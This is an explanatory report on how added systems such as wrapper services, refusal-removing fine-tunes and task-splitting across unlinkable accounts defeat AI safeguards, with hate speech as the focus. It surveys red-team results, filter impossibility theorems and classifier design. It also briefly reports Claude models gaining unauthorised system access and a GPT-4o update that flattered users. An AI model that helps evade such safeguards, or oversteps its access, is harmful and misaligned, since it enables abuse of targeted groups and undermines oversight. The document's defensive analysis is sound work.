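# Misuse of general-purpose AI models through added systems that override their safeguards

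## General-purpose models, their safeguards and the systems added to them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many kinds of tasks and that other people can build into many products. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. The company or person who develops a model and makes it available is its provider. Because a model that can draft cover letters can also draft threats, providers add safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model meant to stop people from using it for harm. The safeguard users notice most is refusal, in which the model declines a request.

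Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a post abusing a religious minority in his town, and the chatbot refuses. He then signs up for another service that looks like a different chatbot but sends his requests to the same model. This service rewords his request so that the model doesn't refuse, repeats it many times with slight variations, and posts the results under several thousand account names. The service has only added software between the man and the model. It hasn't changed the model or broken into the provider's computers. The provider's options for responding depend on which safeguards it still controls.

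### Four layers of safeguards

Providers usually use more than one safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for combining a safety-trained model with filters and monitoring, since each sometimes fails. Four layers of safeguards are relevant to hate speech.

The innermost layer is training. After a model has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing, the provider fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. According to Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview for policymakers, some of these examples are curated pairs of questions and answers that show how to respond to an irresponsible request. Others are the model's own answers, scored by human raters or another AI model. The result is a tendency stored in the model's parameters,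 so no one can look it up or delete it as they could a written rule. The training also makes the model refuse some harmless requests. Only the provider controls this layer, at least until someone else obtains a copy of the model.

The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that an operator places before every user request, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, uses a "chain of command" that ranks its own platform rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, developers and users may override most of its guidelines, within the limits of the platform rules. A bank can therefore limit its chatbot to banking. But the operator of the service in the invented case also ranks as a developer, one step above an ordinary user.

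Classifiers form the third layer. A classifier is a separate model that sorts text into categories, such as hateful and not hateful. A provider can run one on the user's request and another on the model's answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run at once, each a version of Claude that checks for a particular kind of violation. When one detects an attempt to generate spam, for example, Anthropic can immediately add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the answer altogether. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) without using too much computing power or obstructing too many innocent users, which limits how elaborate they can be. The provider runs these classifiers, but a developer can add its own.

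The last layer is account monitoring, which tracks who is asking and how often. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material) among its detection tools. The company assesses the accounts these tools flag and can revoke their access. This layer may matter more than the others for hate speech produced in bulk, because a single nasty sentence can look minor compared with the overall pattern. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses each account's summaries together to catch behaviour that "might appear violative only in aggregate", such as automated influence operations.

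Providers can monitor use less effectively when people reach a model through another company's product. A business that builds on Claude can see its individual users, while Anthropic sees the business. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests, but does not require, that these businesses assign each user an ID and send it in hashed form, which distinguishes users without revealing who they are. Without these IDs, requests from ten thousand people can look to Anthropic like traffic from one customer.

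### What a download removes

All of this describes a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's computers and that people use over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, the numerical parameters that training produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several levels of access between full secrecy and full openness, including hosted models that customers may fine-tune through the provider's interface. For safeguards, though, the important difference is whether people can download the weights.

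After an open-weight model is released, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The claim carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself. The other safeguards no longer apply because whoever runs a copy of the model writes its system prompt. That person can also easily switch off any filter that came with the model, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The provider has no accounts to monitor because the requests never reach its computers.

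| Layer | Who controls it on a hosted model | Who controls it after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The provider | Present at first, but the new holder can alter it |
| System prompt | The provider and the developer, in that order | Whoever runs the copy |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | The provider; developers may add more | Whoever runs the copy, if they want any |
| Account monitoring | The provider, and any business in between | Nobody, unless the new operator sets it up |

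A provider cannot withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. When OpenAI released that model, it warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to bypass refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. Hosting platforms can remove altered copies, which stops casual users but not people who have already saved the files.

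A responsible company that downloads a model can put back the outer layers of protection, such as filters and monitoring, and OpenAI tells developers that they will need to in some contexts. But these safeguards are voluntary once the model is downloaded, and someone who wants abusive text will not add them.

Hate speech also falls outside one of the better defences that open-weight providers have, which is removing hazardous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues describe this as among the most durable measures available, because nobody can restore knowledge that a model never acquired. That seems to hold for whole fields of science and engineering. Casper and colleagues find that it does not hold for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, which is unsurprising because insulting people takes no specialist knowledge. A provider worried about biological weapons can leave out much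 of virology, but no equivalent omission would leave a model fluent and yet unable to denigrate a minority.

Hosting is no guarantee either. The fine-tuning interfaces that some providers offer can override a hosted model's safeguards too, as Tse and colleagues note.

### Supplementary systems and where they act

A supplementary system is software or a service that someone other than the provider builds and adds to a model, and that changes what people can use the model for. This definition covers nearly every product built on a model, and most of them are legitimate. This report is about the ones that defeat the model's safeguards. Both kinds act at the same four places.

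| Where the system acts | A harmless example | A counterpart that defeats safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| On the instructions | A cooking app adds a standing instruction to stick to recipes | A program turns each request into a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have stopped |
| On access to the model | A university gives its staff one login page for several models | A service hides from the provider who is asking, or lets banned users back in |
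| On the weights | A hospital fine-tunes a downloaded model to write up medical notes | Someone fine-tunes a downloaded model until it stops refusing, then shares the copy |
| On the output | A bakery's scheduling tool posts model-written notices about the week's bread | A program spreads abusive text across thousands of fake accounts |

The service in the invented case acts on the instructions, access and output at once. It is also a wrapper service, a supplementary system that passes users' requests to someone else's model and sells or gives away the result under its own name.

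The systems in the middle column often differ little technically from those in the right-hand one. A login page for a university and a login page for people evading a ban may run on much the same code, and a tool that posts about bread can post about anything. This makes it awkward for a provider to write rules about supplementary systems as a class, and OpenAI has loosened its own rules and later partly tightened them. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that in February 2021 the company stated that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were impermissible, and that during 2022 it was still reviewing developers' applications. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 again requires prior approval for services that let third parties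 use OpenAI's models directly, but not for applications that only use a model for their own features.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking without Anthropic's authorisation and reselling or proxying access to Claude by unauthorised means. It also bans building or maintaining tools for deceptive campaigns, including networks of fake personas, so it covers people who write the posting software as well as those who use it. These bans are contract terms, which help a provider cut off a customer it has found.

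One person's work can spread more widely with systems that act on the weights than with the others. Removing a large model's refusals may take skill and expensive hardware, but Tse and colleagues stress that ordinary users need neither, because a professional team can do it once and release the result for everyone. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident, so the hospital with its medical notes could end up with a less guarded model than the one it downloaded.

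A system that acts on a model's output runs after the model has produced the text, so refusal training and classifiers cannot control what the system does with it. Whether the result is hateful can depend on things that are not in the text.

### What counts as hate speech

In its basic sense, hate speech is expression that attacks people, or incites hatred against them, for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. Legal definitions differ by country. *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, defines it broadly as every type of expression that incites, promotes, spreads or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against a person or group, or that denigrates them, because of their real or perceived characteristics, including colour, language, religion, age, disability and sexual orientation. Bulgaria reserved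 the right not to comply with the chapter that contains this definition, because of the term "gender identity".

Anthropic, by contrast, forbids customers to incite or promote "hateful behavior" but does not define it. A separate clause on discrimination lists protected attributes. Unlike the Council of Europe's list, it includes caste and omits age and language, though both lists are open-ended. OpenAI's usage policies ban threats, harassment and "hate-based violence" but do not mention hate speech by name. A state has to be more exact than a provider, because it may fine or imprison a speaker, while a provider is deciding whether to keep a customer. The Council of Europe therefore separates expression that deserves a criminal penalty from expression that calls for civil or administrative law, and from offensive remarks that call only for responses such as counter-speech or education.

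To judge severity, the Council asks authorities to weigh the content together with the speaker's intent and standing, the political situation, the size and nature of the audience, and the way the expression spreads. A journalist covering a man's trial for harassing his neighbour might quote the slur he shouted over the fence, because the slur is the evidence. If she asks a chatbot to shorten the article, a refusal would be a mistake. The Council itself credits journalists with helping to combat hate speech by exposing and condemning it, and OpenAI's published rules for its models appear to allow such requests. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists among them a rule against hateful content directed at protected groups and a rule to comply when users ask for sensitive content to be transformed. If someone then posts the same quoted words a hundred times a day under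 photographs of the neighbour's children, the speaker, intent, audience and manner of spreading have all changed, but a classifier that reads only the text has no information about any of them.

### Misuse and malfunction

A model can produce harmful output without outside interference. For example, a flaw in its training may cause it to insult a user who asked for a train timetable. Models that act on their own can do more serious harm. Anthropic has reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These are failures of the provider's own product, and they raise questions about how the provider trained, tested and contained it. In the invented case, the model refused, as its provider wanted, and another party then built a way round the refusal. A person who types a jailbreak by hand is also misusing the model, but has added no system to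 it and has to do the typing and posting alone.

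## Why a model that refuses can still be part of a harmful system

The service in the invented case had to get around a refusal, but much misuse never triggers one because the abuser asks for nothing that looks harmful. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing as its main example. A phishing email says that a deadline is close and asks the recipient to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails at all.

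### Harm that depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a text does harm depends on who uses it, where and for what, and that the abuser decides how much of that to tell the model. They conclude that safety is mostly a property of the whole system (the model plus the software, people and setting around it), and that work on the model alone cannot secure it. The main defences should therefore go where the output causes harm. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious links, which also catch phishing emails that people wrote themselves.

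The same reasoning applies to much propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information had 50 times the effect of false information. A model that never stated a falsehood could still summarise news stories for someone who adds the misleading part later. Suppose a model accurately summarises a court report about a burglary, and someone then posts the summary every morning under a caption about the burglar's religion. The model has written nothing false or abusive, and refusing to summarise court reports would be absurd.

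Hate speech only partly fits this argument, though. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. They first included intimate images made without consent in that group, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who consented. Even so, they think refusing all nudes is a reasonable tradeoff, while refusing all emails is not. Refusing to write a post that calls for violence against a minority is more like refusing nudes. Such a post has a few legitimate uses, such as the journalist's quotation, but refusing to write one from scratch does little harm to honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument probably applies less strongly to toxic output than to misuse.

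Cullen's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The two positions are similar, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't call model-level work useless. For hate speech, the right balance depends on how much of the material is recognisable from the text alone, which can't be settled from first principles.

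### Harmless parts, harmful whole

An abuser can also hide the context by splitting up the job. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers someone with access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that mostly doesn't. The strong model does the difficult but harmless parts, and the weak model does the easy but harmful parts. The strong model therefore contributes to the harm even though its safeguards work as its provider intended.

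The argument assumes that the abuser has limits, because someone who could produce the harmful result unaided would gain nothing from combining models. Jones and colleagues think this assumption holds when the result is beyond human ability, or when the abuser wants to automate the work and has to settle on a strategy in advance. Mass-produced hate speech falls under automation, since few people can write ten thousand abusive posts, even though almost anyone can write one.

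In one test, models had to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. The gain depends heavily on what the weak model lacks. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus. The test closest to hate speech involved tweets meant to make particular users think worse of a politician. Combining models helped there too, and helped more when the same tweets had to work on two users at once. But GPT-4 simulated the users, so the result isn't evidence that the tweets would persuade real people.

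A strong model probably adds little to crude abuse, because a weak one can already write it. Combining the two is more worrying when a campaign needs something the weak model can't provide, such as text tailored to its readers.

According to Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, a user can get harmful output from a single model by collecting acceptable pieces in separate conversations and assembling them elsewhere. A filter that judges each piece alone has no information about the others. They note that Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in his fiction, where several robots, each doing something apparently innocent, together poison a person. The user does have to know how the pieces fit together, which can be difficult. If the pieces are as basic as letters of the alphabet, the model has not helped the user write a threat.

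Glukhov and colleagues also prove a broader result about filters that judge outputs by meaning. They assume that a model can disguise its answer using any reversible rule the user supplies, and that the filter has no record of which rules the user can reverse. Any innocent-looking answer might then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a consistent filter has to allow everything or nothing. This seems a bigger problem for secret instructions than for hate speech, which needs readers. If an abuser removes the disguise before posting, the platform's moderators see the plain text even though the model's provider did not.

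It is unclear how often abusers split up tasks in practice. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, each divided into about six parts on average, and reports that three guard models classified about 97% of the parts as harmless. The benchmark's designers meant the parts to look harmless, so the figure mostly confirms that they succeeded. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) states that its experiments do not establish how common such attacks are.

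Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that judging requests together works when a monitor can group all the requests that belong to one task, but that an abuser can use accounts the provider cannot connect. If three accounts each ask for one piece of a task, the provider's records are identical whether one person holds all three or they belong to strangers. Any monitor that relies on those records therefore has to treat the two cases alike.

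Account age can sometimes help identify attackers, if innocent users have old accounts and attackers use new ones. Sun and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from what gets blocked. They then tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks, along with 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. No policy stopped the attacks while wrongly blocking at most 1% of those innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. A computer could check the tasks automatically, so the rates may not apply to hate speech, but the point about the two worlds does.

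Better grouping requires a provider to keep and search users' past conversations, which *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists as a privacy problem. The provider also has to decide what to search for, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the full set of harmful aims as unknowable in advance. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) concludes that proper defences will inevitably make models less useful to honest users.

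### Formal limits on filters

The problems so far come from missing information. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit that comes from missing computing power. They consider a filter that screens requests before they reach a model, and they make these assumptions:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
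- Its designers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter cannot use the model's weights.
- Innocent requests are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Certain cryptographic puzzles exist, which are quick to set but take a minimum amount of computing to solve.

Under these conditions, there is a model that gives harmful answers to requests no such filter can tell from innocent ones. The assumption about speed is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive to run, and someone would have to make sure that it was safe too.

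The theorem establishes its result for at least one model, not for every model, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is broader than the theorem. In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues defend the result by arguing that an outside body cannot inspect the models it wants to filter, so its filter would have to work on all of them and one counterexample is enough. This argument is good for a regulator but weaker for a provider guarding a single model that it built. The published version also adds a small experiment in which many known jailbreaks got past two lightweight filters, but those filters could be weak for reasons unrelated to the theorem, so the experiment does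 little to confirm it.

A second theorem concerns filters on the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that harm depends on some measure, such as the eventual effect on the world, that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. An explicit threat containing a slur is usually easy to recognise. The harm in the burglary summary isn't, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument explains why without any cryptography.

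The best reply is that a provider can read its own model's internal states. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) accepts that separate guard models are the best option for someone who can only send requests and read answers, but notes that they miss the information in those states. Ball and colleagues' own conclusion supports this reply, since they reject only safety that comes entirely from outside the model. Reading the internal states may still fail, and Glukhov and colleagues doubt that it could be guaranteed to work.

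Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes the stronger claim that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The argument has a gap, because the statement that his checker cannot verify is about how long a program must be to output a certain prompt, not whether the prompt breaks the rules. Any sound version of the claim would also have to require that the system stay useful, since a finite guardrail that blocks everything would stop every attack.

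Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) emphasise in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. When they put increasingly thorough filters around several models, the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, which can count harmless answers as harmful, so the exact level means little. But as long as there is any chance of a harmful answer, an abuser can keep asking for one.

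### How volume helps and hurts an abuser

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model refuses each harmful request with probability 0.95, and the provider's monitoring flags each one with probability 0.01. Suppose also that the requests are independent and all come from one account. The chance that the model refuses all *n* requests is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The chance that monitoring flags at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

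| Requests | Chance of at least one success | Expected harmful texts | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 1 | 18% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 | 63% |
| 1,000 | above 99.99% | 50 | above 99.99% |

Someone who wants a single abusive text will probably get it within 20 requests without being noticed, but monitoring will almost certainly flag someone who wants 50. Making more requests helps an abuser get past refusals but also makes them easier to detect, so mass production is the kind of misuse that monitoring should catch best.

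However, one flag is weak evidence. If monitoring wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand, 63% of innocent users who make 1,000 requests will have at least one flag. If the provider waited for five flags, it would catch about 97% of abusers who make 1,000 requests and wrongly identify about 0.4% of innocent users who make as many.

The assumption of independence fails first. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. The formula worked well for each individual request. But the chance of success per attempt varied enormously between requests, and for most models the average success rate across all requests rose much more slowly with more attempts than the formula predicts from a single average rate. The exception was a small Llama model that was eventually jailbroken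 on every request.

Suppose a model always refuses nine out of ten kinds of harmful request but complies with the tenth kind half the time. Its average refusal rate is 95%. Twenty attempts at a randomly chosen request would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, compared with 64% if every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success. This difference hinders an abuser who needs one particular answer. But a producer of hate speech may not care which request works, and a thousand requests of the tenth kind would yield about 500 texts, instead of 50 at the uniform 5% rate.

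Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to predict success rates over many attempts. They assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. After many attempts *N*, the share of requests that have still not succeeded shrinks in proportion to *N*^−α, where a smaller α means that more requests have almost no chance of succeeding. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a test that allows only one attempt can rank attacks in the wrong order of danger.

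A classifier's flags are also correlated. If it has never learned a coded insult, it may miss the thousandth use as easily as the first, in which case the 99.99% in the table falls to nearly zero.

The table also applies only if the provider can trace every request to one operator. If an abuser spreads the same 1,000 requests over 50 accounts that nobody can link, each account makes only 20. About nine accounts will have at least one flag, and almost certainly none will have five. The abuser still gets about 50 texts. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks or a cost for each new account as ways to make the requests traceable to one operator again.

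For an open-weight model neither the 0.95 nor the 0.01 holds, since the abuser can train away the refusals and no provider is watching.

### Whether imperfect safeguards deter people

Refusals still stop people who lack the tools to bypass them, and many people who would post abuse on impulse may not spend an evening looking for a jailbreak. Vassilev draws a similar conclusion from his own work. According to a June 2026 account from NIST, the US standards agency where he works, the aim is to keep finding and fixing weaknesses until a new attack takes more resources than attackers have. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter some abusers.

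*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test these claims about human behaviour. A provider would pay testers to get a fixed set of harmful requests past its safeguards, and record how many they completed over time. It would add the time they would lose to account bans. It would then compare the result with an estimate of how long inexperienced abusers are willing to spend, and work out how much more harm would occur with the safeguarded model than without it.

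Clymer and colleagues designed this for large-scale harm, where a serious attempt takes more than two weeks. For hate speech, the useful unit would be minutes per usable post, and the comparison should include whatever the abuser would turn to next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that evading a hosted model's safeguards takes three hours and most casual abusers give up after ten minutes. The safeguards would stop nearly all of them from using that model, but if setting up an unguarded model takes five minutes, many would switch to it.

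A wrapper service reduces the effort its customers need, because one person spends the three hours and each customer only pays a fee. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical provider monitors black markets and buys any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might pay. The price of a working wrapper service would roughly measure how much the safeguards still deter misuse.

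## Tests of safeguards on hosted and downloadable models

Testers usually measure a safeguard by the hours of work or the money needed to defeat it. Most of the tests described here concern weapons, violent attacks or hacking, and providers defend some of those subjects more heavily than anything else. The best results therefore show stronger protection than is typical, and defences against requests for abusive posts may be much weaker.

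### Attacks on hosted models

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO's staff randomly assigned each product to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid. They then tested whether the product would give enough information to plan and carry out the attack, which GAO checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. All four products did, each in under 12 hours. Their safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO's staff got around them with common techniques.

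Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports the companies' objection that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material. GAO accepts that the information wasn't new, but says the products assembled it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. The objection is fair, because only a control group could show how much time the products saved. The companies also said that they had strengthened their safeguards since the test. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid US account, which carries a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. That explanation is less reassuring, since an attacker can also pay for an account.

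Each product faced only one scenario, so the results can't be used to rank the four, and GAO withheld which product produced which plan. The results also don't include a success rate. Raw Story reports that one company's system locked GAO's account, but only after the chatbot had produced the information. This detail is more relevant to hate speech than the headline result. A lock at that point is too late for a bomb plot, which needs one plan, but it would force someone who needs ten thousand posts to start again with a new account.

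The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, and the broadcaster CNN tested more products. They set up accounts for supposed 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland and collected over 700 responses from ten chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported in March 2026 that eight of the ten helped to plan violent attacks. Perplexity and Meta AI did so in nearly every exchange, so a would-be attacker's chance of getting help depended heavily on which chatbot they used.

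The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has the longest series of comparable results. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on a given model across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

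AISI measures safeguards by how long its own experts need to get past them. Davies (2025), who leads the red team (the group that plays the attacker) that does the measuring, calls this "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. The Decoder reports a later result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
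| Another leading model, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, tested on two subjects | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Malicious hacking requests | 6 hours |

The increase from 10 minutes to over 7 hours is real progress. The shorter attack used a weakness that was already public, while AISI had to invent a new attack for the longer one. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. But the rows for a single model show that the progress can be narrow, because the extra protection covered almost only biology. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

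More capable models aren't automatically harder to attack. AISI used data from a public attack competition to compare models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large gains in robustness to companies' investment in particular defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the user communicates with it in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Ball and colleagues' theorem is based on the same gap in ability between a model and its filter.

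The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard may also become a poorer measure of its strength as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates how much money it takes to break a model's safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July, its researchers split known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. Finding one that worked in every field cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything in the test.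 FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of them in this way.

This is consistent with AISI's perfect record, because FAR.AI's software recombined known techniques, while AISI's experts also devise new ones. FAR.AI says an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The dollar figures are useful mainly for comparing models. An attacker can try several models and use the weakest, so the $58 figure matters more to public safety than the $14,000 one. This is especially true for abusive posts, because the weakest of the four models is far more capable than it needs to be to write them.

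OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has since reported a gain in the innermost layer, refusal training. The new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 12 tries at Astra for the same chance of success as two tries at GPT-5.6 Sol. Schaeffer and colleagues found that real attempts vary much more than this assumes. OpenAI also chose the attacks in the set, so the percentages are weak evidence about attacks the company hasn't seen. Still, six times as many attempts would give monitoring roughly six times as many chances to detect the attack.

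### Open-weight models after their refusals are gone

AISI states that basic techniques can remove an open-weight model's refusals. Its experts needed very little time to attack open-weight models, about the same as for poorly defended hosted ones. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. The difference is even larger in practice, because a provider can repair a hosted model after a jailbreak but can't recall altered copies of a downloaded one.

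The altered model can still draw on what it learned before safety training. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) cites an analysis which found that common kinds of fine-tuning may only suppress the activity of a model's toxic parameters. If so, a person who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything, because it already has the ability. Clumsy removal can damage a model, but AISI found that jailbroken models answer nearly as accurately as unguarded ones, which suggests that safeguards and ability are fairly separate.

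Open-weight models also have a lot of ability to keep when their safeguards are overridden. In mid-2026 AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A delay of a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems against hacking, but it gives almost no protection against hate speech, since models could write fluent abuse years ago.

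### Classifiers trained on written rules

The best-defended hosted systems depend heavily on classifiers. Anthropic trains some of its classifiers on a set of written rules that it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the method, which has four main steps:

1. The developers write down which kinds of content are harmful and which are permissible. A rule might forbid instructions for making a nerve agent and allow a school chemistry lesson.
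2. A language model generates a very large number of example requests and answers that fit the rules.
3. The developers vary these examples and add a large pool of ordinary, harmless text, so that the classifiers learn not to block everything that mentions chemistry.
4. They train one classifier on users' requests and another on the model's answers.

The answer classifier checks the model's answer as it is being written, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. The request classifier checks for attempts to get past the answer classifier, such as an instruction to disguise the answer. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting real ones.

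AISI's figures give an outside estimate of the gain. AISI attributes the increase from 10 minutes to over 7 hours to added layers of safeguards at several companies, citing Anthropic's classifiers as one example. It also credits better refusal training and faster repair of jailbreaks, so the classifiers don't account for the whole fortyfold increase.

If the classifier in the original design checks an answer in isolation, a user may be able to evade it by first giving the model a code. For example, if each forbidden word is replaced with the name of a fruit, the answer looks like a shopping list. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) instead uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation and so may detect the code. Glukhov and colleagues' argument still applies if the user's key is nowhere in the conversation, but that attack is harder because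 the model must be able to write in the code.

Longer reading takes more computing power, and the successor system avoids most of the increase with a cascade. A first classifier, which needs little computing power, reads all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second, which needs much more. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the first classifier adds 1% to the computing power needed for each answer it reads, the second adds 50%, and the first passes on 2% of traffic. The average increase is then 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 2%, compared with 50% if the second classifier read everything. However, the second classifier never reads what the first one misses. If the first catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second confirms 95% of those, the cascade stops 93%.

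False alarms fall in the same way. If the first classifier passes on 2% of exchanges, nearly all of them harmless, and the second, which uses more computing power, wrongly blocks 1% of those, the system blocks about one harmless exchange in 5,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the complete system meets the strict limits on false alarms and computation that a product in daily use requires.

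It also uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal states. The model computes these states anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* argued for using this information. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind to GPT-5.6 to detect hacking abuse.

### Removing dangerous knowledge and resisting tampering

Protection for open-weight models has to be built into the weights. A provider can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model so that later alterations are less effective.

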